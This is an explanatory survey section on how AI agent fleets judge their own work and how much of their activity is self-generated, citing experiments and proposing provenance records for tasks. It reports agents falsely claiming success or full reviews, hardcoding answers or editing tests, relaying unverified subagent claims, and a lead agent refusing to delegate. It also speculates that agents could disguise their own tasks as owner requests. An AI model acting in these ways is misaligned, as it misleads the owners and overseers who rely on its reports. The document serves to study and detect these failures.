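In-band evaluation means judging work only from what the agents produced. Out-of-band evaluation means judging it from records of the outside world that the agents cannot edit. The shop's reviewing agent is evaluating in-band when it reads the new shipping code and the coding agent's explanation. The payment company's record of what customers paid after changing their address is out-of-band evidence, because no agent at the shop can edit it.

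Either a person or a program can judge in-band, and either can avoid it. An owner who reads only the coding agent's report is judging in-band, while a short script that compares real payments with the price list is not. Tests can also be in-band or not. In the Codex review cycle, for example, the tests that used fake services could pass regardless of what the real application did.

### A signup page with simulated visitors

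In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent the same and varied how its work was judged. The agent edited a small website to get as many visitors as possible to sign up. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text.

The visitors were simulated. After each change, a program checked whether the site had a clear sign-up button and measured the page size, the number of steps and the length of the text. A formula turned these four features into a probability of signing up, and the program counted signups in a fixed group of visitors. It reused the same random numbers within each run, so the count could change only if the site did.

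The agent could not see the formula, reach the simulator, or read anything from it. The two ran in separate containers on unconnected networks, though the simulator could read the finished pages. Before every run, Park and Choi placed a secret string on the simulator's side and confirmed that the agent could not fetch it, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

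The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the self-judged loop, a change was kept if the agent edited the files and gave a reason. In the second arrangement, a stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the current site and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. In the third, an out-of-band evaluator kept a change only if simulated signups had risen. Rejected changes were undone. Each arrangement ran three times for six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

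The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cases, but signups stayed level or fell in 56% of them. Each arrangement had eight real improvements and ten changes that brought no gain.

| | Self-judged | Text-reading judge | Out-of-band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| Real improvements rejected, out of 8 | 0 | 3 (38%) | 0 |
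| Signups at the best point, on average | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end, on average | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The site started at 33.3 signups on average, and even the self-judged loop more than doubled that before signups fell 19% from their peak. In the loop's first run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps and signups rose from 33 to 47. A clearer headline and button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added a line about other customers, an email field on the landing page and a testimonial, all common advice for such pages. Signups fell to 91, though the loop had recorded six improvements over the run.

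The text-reading judge did better, but it still made mistakes. It accepted a restyled section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, because it judged that they had broken some links. It could measure the page's length from the text, but the text contained no information about how visitors would respond to that length.

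These percentages rest on very few cases. The 44% is four changes out of nine, and the 38% is three out of eight. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would have accepted four or fewer of the ten bad ones about a third of the time, so the experiment can't establish that this judge was better than chance. One of the three rejections counted as wrong was arguably right. The judge refused to remove email verification because that would only bring in unverified signups. The simulator counted the removal as a gain of seven, but a real business might well agree with the judge.

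In another version, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the out-of-band evaluator had accepted its change, not how much signups had moved. This version ended at 110.0 signups, close to the 113.0 reached when the agent saw the full figures. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from rejecting bad changes, not from giving the agent better information, though again there were only three runs.

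### When the answer is on the page

In a second task, the site had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. This time the same judge made no errors. It rejected the wording changes and other minor edits that the agent kept making after the page had met all five requirements. The self-judged loop accepted them, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

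The same judge failed on the first task, where success depended on visitors' behaviour, and succeeded on the second, where it could check success in the text. The comparison is useful but not strict, because a useless edit on the second task did no harm, while the bad changes the judge accepted on the first all lost signups.

### What the design settled in advance

Some of the results were guaranteed by the setup. The self-judged loop accepts every change by design, so its error rate is the share of the agent's changes that brought no gain. The out-of-band evaluator accepts a change only when the measure that defines success goes up, so its error rate is zero by definition and its site can never get worse by that measure.

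The size of the gap also depends on the simulator's formula. If testimonials had increased signups, the self-judged loop would have looked better. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in reality too, and cite research on online experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas experts favoured did not help. They claim only that the gap exists, and call their study a pilot. It used one agent model, and they had not formally frozen their preregistered plan. They also changed the definition of an error. The original counted only accepted changes that left signups exactly level, and all three arrangements would have scored zero. The new definition also counts accepted changes that reduced signups, which is sensible because a loss is worse than no change.

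Real measurements are also slower and noisier than the simulator, so an out-of-band measure can be wrong even though it prevents the agents from deciding the result. Suppose 1,000 people visit the online shop each week and 3% of them buy something. A change that lifts this to 3.3% raises weekly orders from about 30 to 33, but chance alone typically moves the count by five or six. If the fleet kept a change only when orders rose from one week to the next, it would reject this improvement more than a third of the time.

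### Sixty-one cycles of analysis

The experiment grew out of a real case. A consumer web service, which Park and Choi do not name, ran an autonomous loop for 61 cycles over about six weeks. One agent set the direction and others carried out the work. The loop judged each cycle from its own conversation and analysis, and a cycle passed if it produced a new way of looking at the problem.

The loop passed all 57 cycles that it evaluated. Over the same period, every outside measure was zero or flat, including visits, signups, payments and the number of pages indexed by search engines. The loop detected the stagnation, but this made no difference because an analysis of why nothing was happening also counted as a new way of looking at the problem.

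This comes close to self-perpetuating work. The value condition appears to be met, since six weeks of activity changed nothing that anyone outside could measure. The continuation condition is less certain, because a loop starts its next cycle regardless of what the last one produced, and nobody counted how many new tasks each analysis led to.

There was also no comparison case, and many new web services attract no customers in six weeks even when people run them. The service later switched to a verifier that checked outside results, and the next cycles moved from analysis to releasing things. But the switch changed the evaluator and the definition of success at the same time, and the account doesn't report any customers after the switch.

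### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents reported with what they did in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund, which Advani calls false success. False success accounted for a little under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, and occurred in 6% of all conversations across the three domains.

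In telecom, the third domain, false reports made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer there could also check the state of the system, and this independent checking may have discouraged false reports. But this was one domain with 15 cases, and it may differ from the other two in more ways than this. On a separate benchmark, coding agents claimed success in three-quarters of the failed runs that ended with a clear status report. Those agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

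Advani then asked five language models to spot the false successes and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because a confident closing message tended to convince them. A simple statistical classifier reached about 0.83 from the text alone, so the text contained clues that the judges had missed. This complicates Park and Choi's conclusion that what an evaluator can see matters more than how good it is. But the classifier depended on outside records, because it had learned those clues from conversations whose real outcomes were known.

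Newer models also overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve recent models to review sets of files that fitted comfortably within their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unread. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. For the shop, a closed review task is therefore poor evidence that anyone reviewed the whole change.

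Agents still benefit from checking their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents' first complete solutions to a set of difficult command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their solutions, and afterwards fixed enough mistakes to raise their accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. When a check reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

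Part of the reason may be that a verifier often has the same information as the worker, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The paper cites a test with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

### Inflated counts and wrong progress reports

An agent can also misjudge its own progress. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from code repositories while a hidden checker counted the distinct valid ones. They define progress inflation as reporting a higher count than the checker has verified.

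False claims of completion were uncommon. In a second experiment with small data tasks, 22 of 24 combinations of model and control program produced none. The agents mostly failed by stopping early, running out of steps or submitting the same item again. In the basic setup with GPT-4.1 mini, nearly nine in ten submissions were duplicates, so measuring the agent's progress by its activity would have overestimated it many times over.

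Preventing agents from stopping early didn't solve the problem. With a program that blocked unsupported claims of completion, agents finished none of the data tasks because they kept repeating themselves. With one that also tracked which items had passed, they finished between 25% and 50%. The commercial tools Claude Code and Codex reached a target of 50 items in seven of nine tasks, but a target of 100 in only three of nine.

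Agents can also underestimate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a label for the stage they had reached, and compared it with the actual state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of a task. When models did badly mid-task, most of their wrong labels named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra was always right mid-task once the researchers removed some extra formatting, but it recognised only 48% of finished tasks as finished. Some of this may be reasonable caution about closing a case before the customer confirms that the problem is solved. In a fleet, though, another agent may pick up a finished task that is left open.

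In one test that resembles a handover between agents, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the model needed for scripted tasks and told it that another system would do the remaining step. The share of reports that wrongly called the task complete rose from 6% to 64%. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered more, but an agent that hands over an unfinished task may be prone to the same mistake.

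### When reading the code is enough

The best evidence in favour of a text-reading judge comes from programming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a setting where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the tests. The researchers then tried to detect cheating with tests the agents had never seen, and with a judge that read only the problem and the final code.

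On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 as the judge caught all the cheating the researchers knew of and raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added little, and three of Claude Code's solutions passed all of them by using a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. In this case, reading the work was more informative than measuring it independently.

This fits Park and Choi's second task, since anyone who reads a program can see answers copied into it. But there was little cheating to find, because by the study's percentages, Codex and Claude Code cheated on the clear problems in only about four of 290 solutions. The researchers also did not check every solution that the judge passed, and they note that others have had less success with judges on larger code bases.

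The shop has both kinds of task. A capable reviewer can see from the code whether the shop still adds the shipping charge twice, so in-band review may be enough for task 1. However, a reviewer cannot tell by reading whether anyone needs the page on shipping rules.

### From one agent to a fleet

Across these studies, an agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. Review by another model helps most when the reviewer can tell from the work itself whether it succeeded. Progress toward a goal such as more signups needs an outside measurement. Most of the studies tested a single agent, or an agent and a judge, so applying their results to a fleet is an extrapolation.

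There is less evidence on groups of agents, but it supports the same conclusion. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to subagents, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that accepted claims from others without checking them, or noticed a discrepancy and did nothing. Lead agents routinely filed their results before the agents they had asked for help had replied, more often in larger teams.

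None of these studies measured how self-judging affects the number of new tasks. Self-judging could reduce R, because an agent that overlooks a fault doesn't file a task to fix it. It could also raise R through false alarms. Luo and colleagues found few of these, but most of the first solutions they tested were wrong, so there were plenty of real errors to find. Suppose the shop's agents get 90 of every 100 changes right and check them as accurately as in that study. They would catch about six of the ten faulty changes and wrongly flag about eight of the 90 good ones. If each flag became a task, more than half of the new tasks would have nothing to fix, and the agents could still close them all as done.

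## What coordination costs and when it pays

Some of the shop's internal tasks are coordination overhead, which a single agent would have very little of. The five agents tell each other which files they are editing, wait for each other's results, review each other's changes and make repairs when two of them have edited the same function.

A shared job requires some overhead. When the mail agent passes the complaint about the double shipping charge to the coding agent, the message doesn't help the customer directly, but there would be no fix without it. Overhead of this kind depends on the size of the job and the team, and it stops when the job is done. Overhead can also create more overhead, if each message requires an answer or each repair causes another conflict. As with tasks, if every message prompts 0.9 further messages on average, a fix that needs ten messages ends up taking 100.

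Both kinds increase spending in the same way. To tell them apart, the owner would need to know what prompted each piece of work, or at least what share of the spending went to work that agents started themselves. Most experiments on coordination measure only how much overhead a team adds.

### Amdahl's law and the number of channels

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel, n processors finish the job faster by a factor of

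1/((1 − p) + p/n).

The same limit applies to agents. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and a team can split nine hours of that work. Five agents need 1 + 9/5 = 2.8 hours, so they are about 3.6 times as fast as one. No team, however large, could be more than ten times as fast, because one hour of the work can't be split.

Amdahl's law leaves out coordination overhead. If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 channels between them, which is 10 for five agents and 4,950 for a hundred. The number grows on the order of n squared, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples it. If all messages go through a lead, there are only n − 1 channels, but the lead must handle every message.

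To see how the two effects combine, suppose that each channel holds up the ten-hour job by three minutes.

| Agents | Working time, in hours | Channels | Coordination, in hours | Total, in hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 15 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 45 | 2.25 | 4.15 |
| 20 | 1.45 | 190 | 9.5 | 10.95 |

In this example, six agents finish fastest, and twenty take longer than one agent working alone. But none of the work creates more work. Each channel adds three minutes only once, and all the overhead ends when the job does.

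### Twenty functions and up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* describes the most direct test of these ideas. Teams of one to five agents, all using the same model, wrote 20 short Python functions, and the researchers supplied tests for each function. In the most parallel version, 18 of the functions were independent of one another, while in the most serial version, 16 formed a chain in which each needed the one before it. Either the program assigned the functions before the run, or the agents claimed them as they went.

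| | Assigned in advance | Claimed by agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of test failures | 4 | 19 |
| Median extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical self-organising team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Its members edited the same files at the same time, replaced each other's finished work and started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Most of these problems would count as misalignment between agents in the MAST taxonomy.

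Self-organising teams spent less time waiting for slow agents because others could take over the remaining functions, but this one advantage didn't make up for the conflicts.

The 19 test failures occurred while the agents were working, so they aren't a count of faults in the finished code. The timings leave out runs that hit the round limit. Only self-organising teams hit it, and the researchers had to repeat 91 of those runs. The real difference in speed was therefore probably larger than the difference between the medians.

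Among the self-organising teams, larger ones used more tokens but were no faster. Assigning work in advance didn't always prevent this waste. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned functions used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast.

The agents used some of those tokens on conversation. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of replies did nothing to advance the job. An agent with no work left repeatedly announced that it was idle, congratulated a colleague called Dev1 on each finished function and finally offered to "stand by and cheer them on". In another run, a Claude agent called Dev3 reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked by an unfinished function that, according to its own message, belonged to Dev3.

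The idle agent kept writing messages because the program asked every agent for a reply in every round. The messages resemble self-perpetuating work, but they stopped when Dev1 finished. The agents also couldn't add to the list of 20 functions, so the experiment could not have produced a growing chain of tasks. It measures how much overhead a team adds to a fixed job.

### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

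Whether a team is worth its overhead depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and the same total computing budget. Across all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, but the difference varied enormously.

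On financial analysis, a team of agents with a lead scored 0.631 on average, 80.8% higher than a single agent's 0.349. One agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. The lead then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another, and its research lacked breadth and depth.

On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, for example, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, was necessary. The other two agents' internal tasks were useless, but didn't lead to further tasks.

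The 70% loss came from a team whose agents worked separately. A program then joined their answers without comparing them, so the team had no way to catch mistakes. This kind of team also had the lowest overhead, 58% relative to a single agent, so choosing a team for its low overhead can be a mistake. Teams with a lead had an overhead of 285%, and those that combined a lead with direct messages between workers reached 515%.

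Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results include exceptions. On a set of office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, and teams without a lead did slightly better, at 66.4%. On command-line tasks, single agents averaged only 34.4%, well below the threshold, but a team with a lead scored 19% lower. Their full statistical model, which uses many more factors, picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. It explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well they will do.

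The fixed budget also matters because each agent in a team of four had fewer steps than an agent working alone, and every message used up part of the budget. A company that gives each new agent its own full budget might see better results, but it would pay more.

Sometimes a job has to be shared because no agent has all the information. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,620 experiments with teams of two to 100 agents. Each agent received part of the data, and the whole team had to arrive at the same answer. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect everyone's partial results. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent might need data from any other. For comparison, the researchers gave all the data to a single agent. The amount of data grew with team size, so the single agent's job became harder too. The table lists success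 rates for one of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Team size | Easiest tasks: one agent | Easiest tasks: team | Hardest tasks: one agent | Hardest tasks: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Teams did worse at every size. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, total message traffic surprisingly grew only in proportion to team size. The published figures work out to about 14 messages per agent in teams of both 20 and 100. The number of possible channels grows roughly with the square of team size, but these agents left most of theirs unused.

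That restraint was part of the problem. In 37% of the runs Liu and colleagues classified, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information, one of them after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In other runs, they miscalculated despite having the data, or never agreed on an answer. One team of 100 submitted 12 different answers to the same question. On the hardest tasks, having one agent emerge as leader didn't help, because the leader then had more data than it could handle. Agents checked their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not they succeeded, so the amount of checking is a poor indicator of whether a team is making progress.

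Liu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and stronger ones may lose less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts did better still, choosing correctly nearly every time.

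### The $50 planning budget

In one experiment, coordination seems to have used up the entire budget. Jeremy McEntire, an engineering manager, writes in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* that a pipeline of agents, each doing one stage of the work and passing the result to the next, spent all $50 on planning and completed none of 28 tasks, while a single agent completed all 28. He presents the underlying research in *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026).

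McEntire gives a different account in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, where the pipeline spent $1.90, less than 4% of its budget, on five planning stages and never wrote any code. The 28 tasks also appear to be points on a scoring scheme for one project, the server side of an application made up of seven services. The results for the other two arrangements in Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making* fit this reading. A team with a lead achieved 64%, or 18 points out of 28, and eight agents that coordinated through shared files achieved 32%, or 9 points.

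The pipeline's result of zero is still a complete failure. By McEntire's account, each planning stage looked productive, but the stages never produced a final plan. The value condition therefore holds, but the continuation condition does not, because the pipeline stopped after five stages with $48 left.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between the arrangements was due to coordination. McEntire reports that the lead in the second team refused to delegate because it considered the handovers too risky. If the lead did the work itself, delegation can't explain why the team scored ten points lower than the single agent. Differences of this size might partly be luck, and a single project can't rule that out.

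McEntire has also calculated that overhead rises from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with fifteen if they all communicate with each other. The paper's summary lists the variation between models as exactly zero. Measurements of real models would almost certainly differ at least slightly, so these percentages probably come from a formula based on the number of communication channels.

One example from the interview is closer to self-perpetuating overhead. Reviewing agents rejected code four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. This must have happened in another run, since the pipeline that scored zero had no code to review. Each rejection sends work back for revision and another review, so reviewers that can always find something to object to could keep the cycle going indefinitely. Four rejections are too few to tell whether these reviewers would have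 done so.

### Forty-five agents in search of flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most striking result in favour of coordination. It gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by independent agents that were each assigned their own section of code.

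The gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks, because the coordinating agents used more tokens (27 million against 6.5 million) and could search more code. They found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but roughly half of the coordinating agents' 266 flaws lay outside each project's core code, where the independent agents were not allowed to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when it counts only the core code. A fairer test would have given the independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search all the code.

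Coordination did change how the agents worked. They built tools for themselves and specialised in particular types of flaw without being told to. They also found different flaws, with only 12 appearing in both sets. They kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign by the end of the run that the extra work had stopped being useful. This is a good example of a fleet that should keep generating its own work, provided the separate agent judged the flaws correctly.

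The job suited a team because the agents hardly depended on each other. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't break anyone else's work. To test a job with more dependencies, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for the web in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes through pull requests (requests to merge new code into the shared version). With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

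Newer models merged most of their pull requests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by having each agent work almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged most of it. In Amdahl's terms, keeping to separate files reduces coordination overhead but doesn't make an interdependent job easier to divide.

None of this produced a good game. Every model's games were too fast for people to play, had baffling interfaces and were extremely hard to learn. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. The share of merged pull requests, an in-band measure, improved greatly from one generation of models to the next, but the games remained useless to players. Watching only that number would have misled an owner into thinking the fleet had learned to build games.

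Copies of the same model can also interfere with each other by making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. They had no other means of coordinating, so they set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

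This resembles the retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated, since a crowded queue gives every agent a reason to ask more often. The requests were repetitions, not new tasks, so they did not change R, but almost all of the activity was useless. Too little coordination led to this waste. A short message agreeing on whose turn it was would have taken far less work than two million requests, and Anthropic suggests a shared forum as a possible remedy.

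### Proofs by dozens of agents

The strongest counterexamples to all these difficulties come from mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math reported, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In November Anthropic reported, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, that dozens of agents working under one researcher had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

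These were large jobs with many dependencies, the kind on which the game-building swarms failed. One obvious difference is that these fleets had a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. We can only infer how much the checker contributed to their success, because a fair test would require the same fleets to attempt the same proofs without it.

The checker probably helped most by keeping errors from accumulating. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. A checker catches a faulty step before anyone builds on it, and the agent can try again.

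It should also reduce the need for communication. An agent that wants to use another agent's lemma (an intermediate result) needs the lemma's statement but not its proof. The shop's reviewing agent, by contrast, must read much of the same code as the agent that wrote the fix. Proof assistants such as Lean also let an agent use a lemma before anyone has proved it, as long as someone proves it later. Agents can then work on a chain of dependent results in parallel, which raises p in Amdahl's law.

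But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because the teams that wrote 20 Python functions had ready-made tests and still lost time when they had to divide the work themselves. Similarly, Liang argues that better checking reduces the effort people spend verifying and correcting agents' work, but that someone still has to specify what the agents should do.

Mathematicians had already done much of the planning for the two theorems, because their published proofs divided each theorem into smaller results and indicated the order in which to prove them. People also directed both fleets. The game-building agents had no such plan, and no program could check whether a game was fun. It seems likely that the checker made it easier for agents to rely on each other's work, and that the existing proofs and the people in charge made the work easier to divide. These human contributions may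 have been as important as the checker.

The two projects also do not show that coordination was efficient. The number of days measures how quickly the fleets finished, not how many tokens they used or how many lemmas they proved and then discarded. Some unplanned work was clearly useful. Axiom's project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Repairing such errors is internal work, but mathematicians outside the fleet can use the corrections.

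A checker also can't determine whether a lemma is needed. It would accept every correct lemma a fleet proved, even if the fleet went on forever without getting any closer to the theorem.

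## How to detect self-generated work

To find out whether a fleet's work is mostly self-generated, its owner needs to know what caused each task and what happened to the result. Most task lists record only part of this. Spending figures and loop warnings are easier to get, but they can miss a chain of different, well-executed tasks that nobody needs.

### What to record for each task

Provenance is the recorded chain from a task back to the request or event that first caused it. A useful record lists the task's creator, its parent (the task it came from), the original request, the cost and whoever used the result. The shop's five tasks all go back to one complaint. Their records might look like this (the costs are invented).

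| Task | Creator | Parent | Cost | Who has used the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the shipping charge | Mail agent | None | $3.00 | The customer |
| 2. Review the fix | Coding agent | Task 1 | $2.00 | The coding agent |
| 3. Test address changes | Reviewing agent | Task 2 | $1.50 | Nobody yet, as the test has never failed |
| 4. Document the shipping rules | Testing agent | Task 3 | $2.50 | Nobody |
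| 5. Check the gift-wrapping fee | Documentation agent | Task 4 | $1.00 | Not yet known |

The internal share is 80% by number of tasks and 70% by cost. Counting by creator alone would give 100%, because an agent entered the customer's complaint. Scheduled tasks can cause the opposite mistake. If an agent sets up a daily check, each day's task seems to come from a clock rather than the fleet, so the record should include the task that created the schedule.

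W3C PROV, a general standard for such records, links data and activities to the people or programs responsible for them. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended it to cover agents' prompts, model calls and tools. They tried it on a 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer of metal influences its decision about the next. Researchers can query the records to find which later outputs a decision affected. The same query on a task list would return all of a task's descendants.

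The parent link is the weak point. An agent using Beads can easily leave it out, because creating a task and linking it to its parent are separate commands. If agents omit a quarter of the links, a fleet with R = 0.95 appears to have R = 0.71, and the unlinked tasks look like outside requests.

Having the program write the link is safer, because it has a record of which task an agent was working on when the agent created a new one. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory that works this way: when an agent saves a note, the system automatically lists the sources the agent could see and the earlier notes it had retrieved. This prevents omissions but can add false links, because the agent may have ignored some of what it saw. If a task ends up with two parents, the owner should count half of the task toward each parent, or R will be too high.

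Agents under pressure to keep the internal share low could also ask the owner to approve each new task and then record the task as the owner's request. The fleet would then appear to the owner to do only what people asked for.

### Estimating R from a task list

Parent links make it possible to estimate R by dividing the number of child tasks by the number of tasks that could have produced them, but the estimate is too low if newer tasks have yet to produce all their children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop has closed 200 tasks, which have 150 children so far. That gives R = 0.75, or four tasks per customer request. But the 100 oldest tasks have 95 children, while the 100 newest have only 55. If the newer tasks catch up, R is nearer 0.95, and each request leads to 20 tasks.

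The newer tasks have fewer children because they have had less time to gain them. A task can gain children after it closes, for example when a reviewer reads the change a week later or a new test fails. Including recent tasks therefore biases the estimate downward, and even 0.95 may be too low if the oldest tasks are still gaining children.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count how many people each patient infects. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* uses a simulated epidemic to show that these counts are always too low near the end of the data, even when every case is reported immediately, unless researchers adjust for infections that haven't happened yet. In *Non-Markovian dynamics and effective reproduction number in COVID-19*, researchers counted infections in contact-tracing records from Cyprus and warned that this undercount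 makes their measure unsuitable for real-time monitoring.

One remedy is to compare tasks at the same age. If the older 100 also had about 55 children when they were as young as the newer 100 are now, the two groups will probably end up with similar totals. If they had only 40, R may be rising.

A quicker way to estimate R is to divide the number of internal tasks created today by the number of tasks closed today. If agents close 60 tasks and create 48, R is about 0.8. This avoids waiting for future child tasks, but it works only while the workload is steady. In a growing fleet, many of today's new tasks come from the smaller number of tasks closed earlier, so the estimate is again too low.

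Small samples also make R uncertain. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, 100 old tasks with 95 children are consistent with any R between about 0.76 and 1.14, so the shop couldn't tell whether its chains would die out. Narrowing the range to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 1,460 tasks, and more if a few tasks produce most of the children. The Cyprus researchers calculated their range by repeatedly resampling the recorded counts, which avoids assuming a Poisson distribution.

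If tasks have no parent links, an owner could try to infer from their timing which ones caused others, as *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* does for market events. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) identifies several effects that significantly bias such estimates. A fleet would probably have its own sources of bias. For example, if five agents start every morning at nine, their tasks will arrive in a burst even if none of them caused another.

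R raises false alarms when agents split a useful job into many parts, as in the search of 1,000 files. It can also miss waste if agents combine several unnecessary jobs into one task. Agents rewarded for a low R would have a reason to combine jobs this way, so the owner should also track the total cost per customer request.

### Who started the turn?

*Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) gives the clearest spending figures from a working fleet. SoluTerminal makes an app for running coding agents side by side and uses it to build its own products. From 1 to 8 November 2026, 57% of the company's spending on Claude went on turns started by another agent's message. Turns started by people accounted for about 20%, and the post doesn't explain the remaining 23%.

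The company asked its own agents to work out these figures. They counted weighted token units, not dollars, and left out the agents that ran on Codex. The post gives neither the weights nor the method for tracing each turn to its cause, so outsiders can't check the percentages.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that 57% of the money was wasted. At SoluTerminal, a person mostly talks to lead agents, which can start their own teams. If someone asks a lead for a new feature and the lead messages four workers, a person started one turn and an agent started four, but all five serve the person's request. More delegation would raise the share of turns started by agents even if every worker did something useful.

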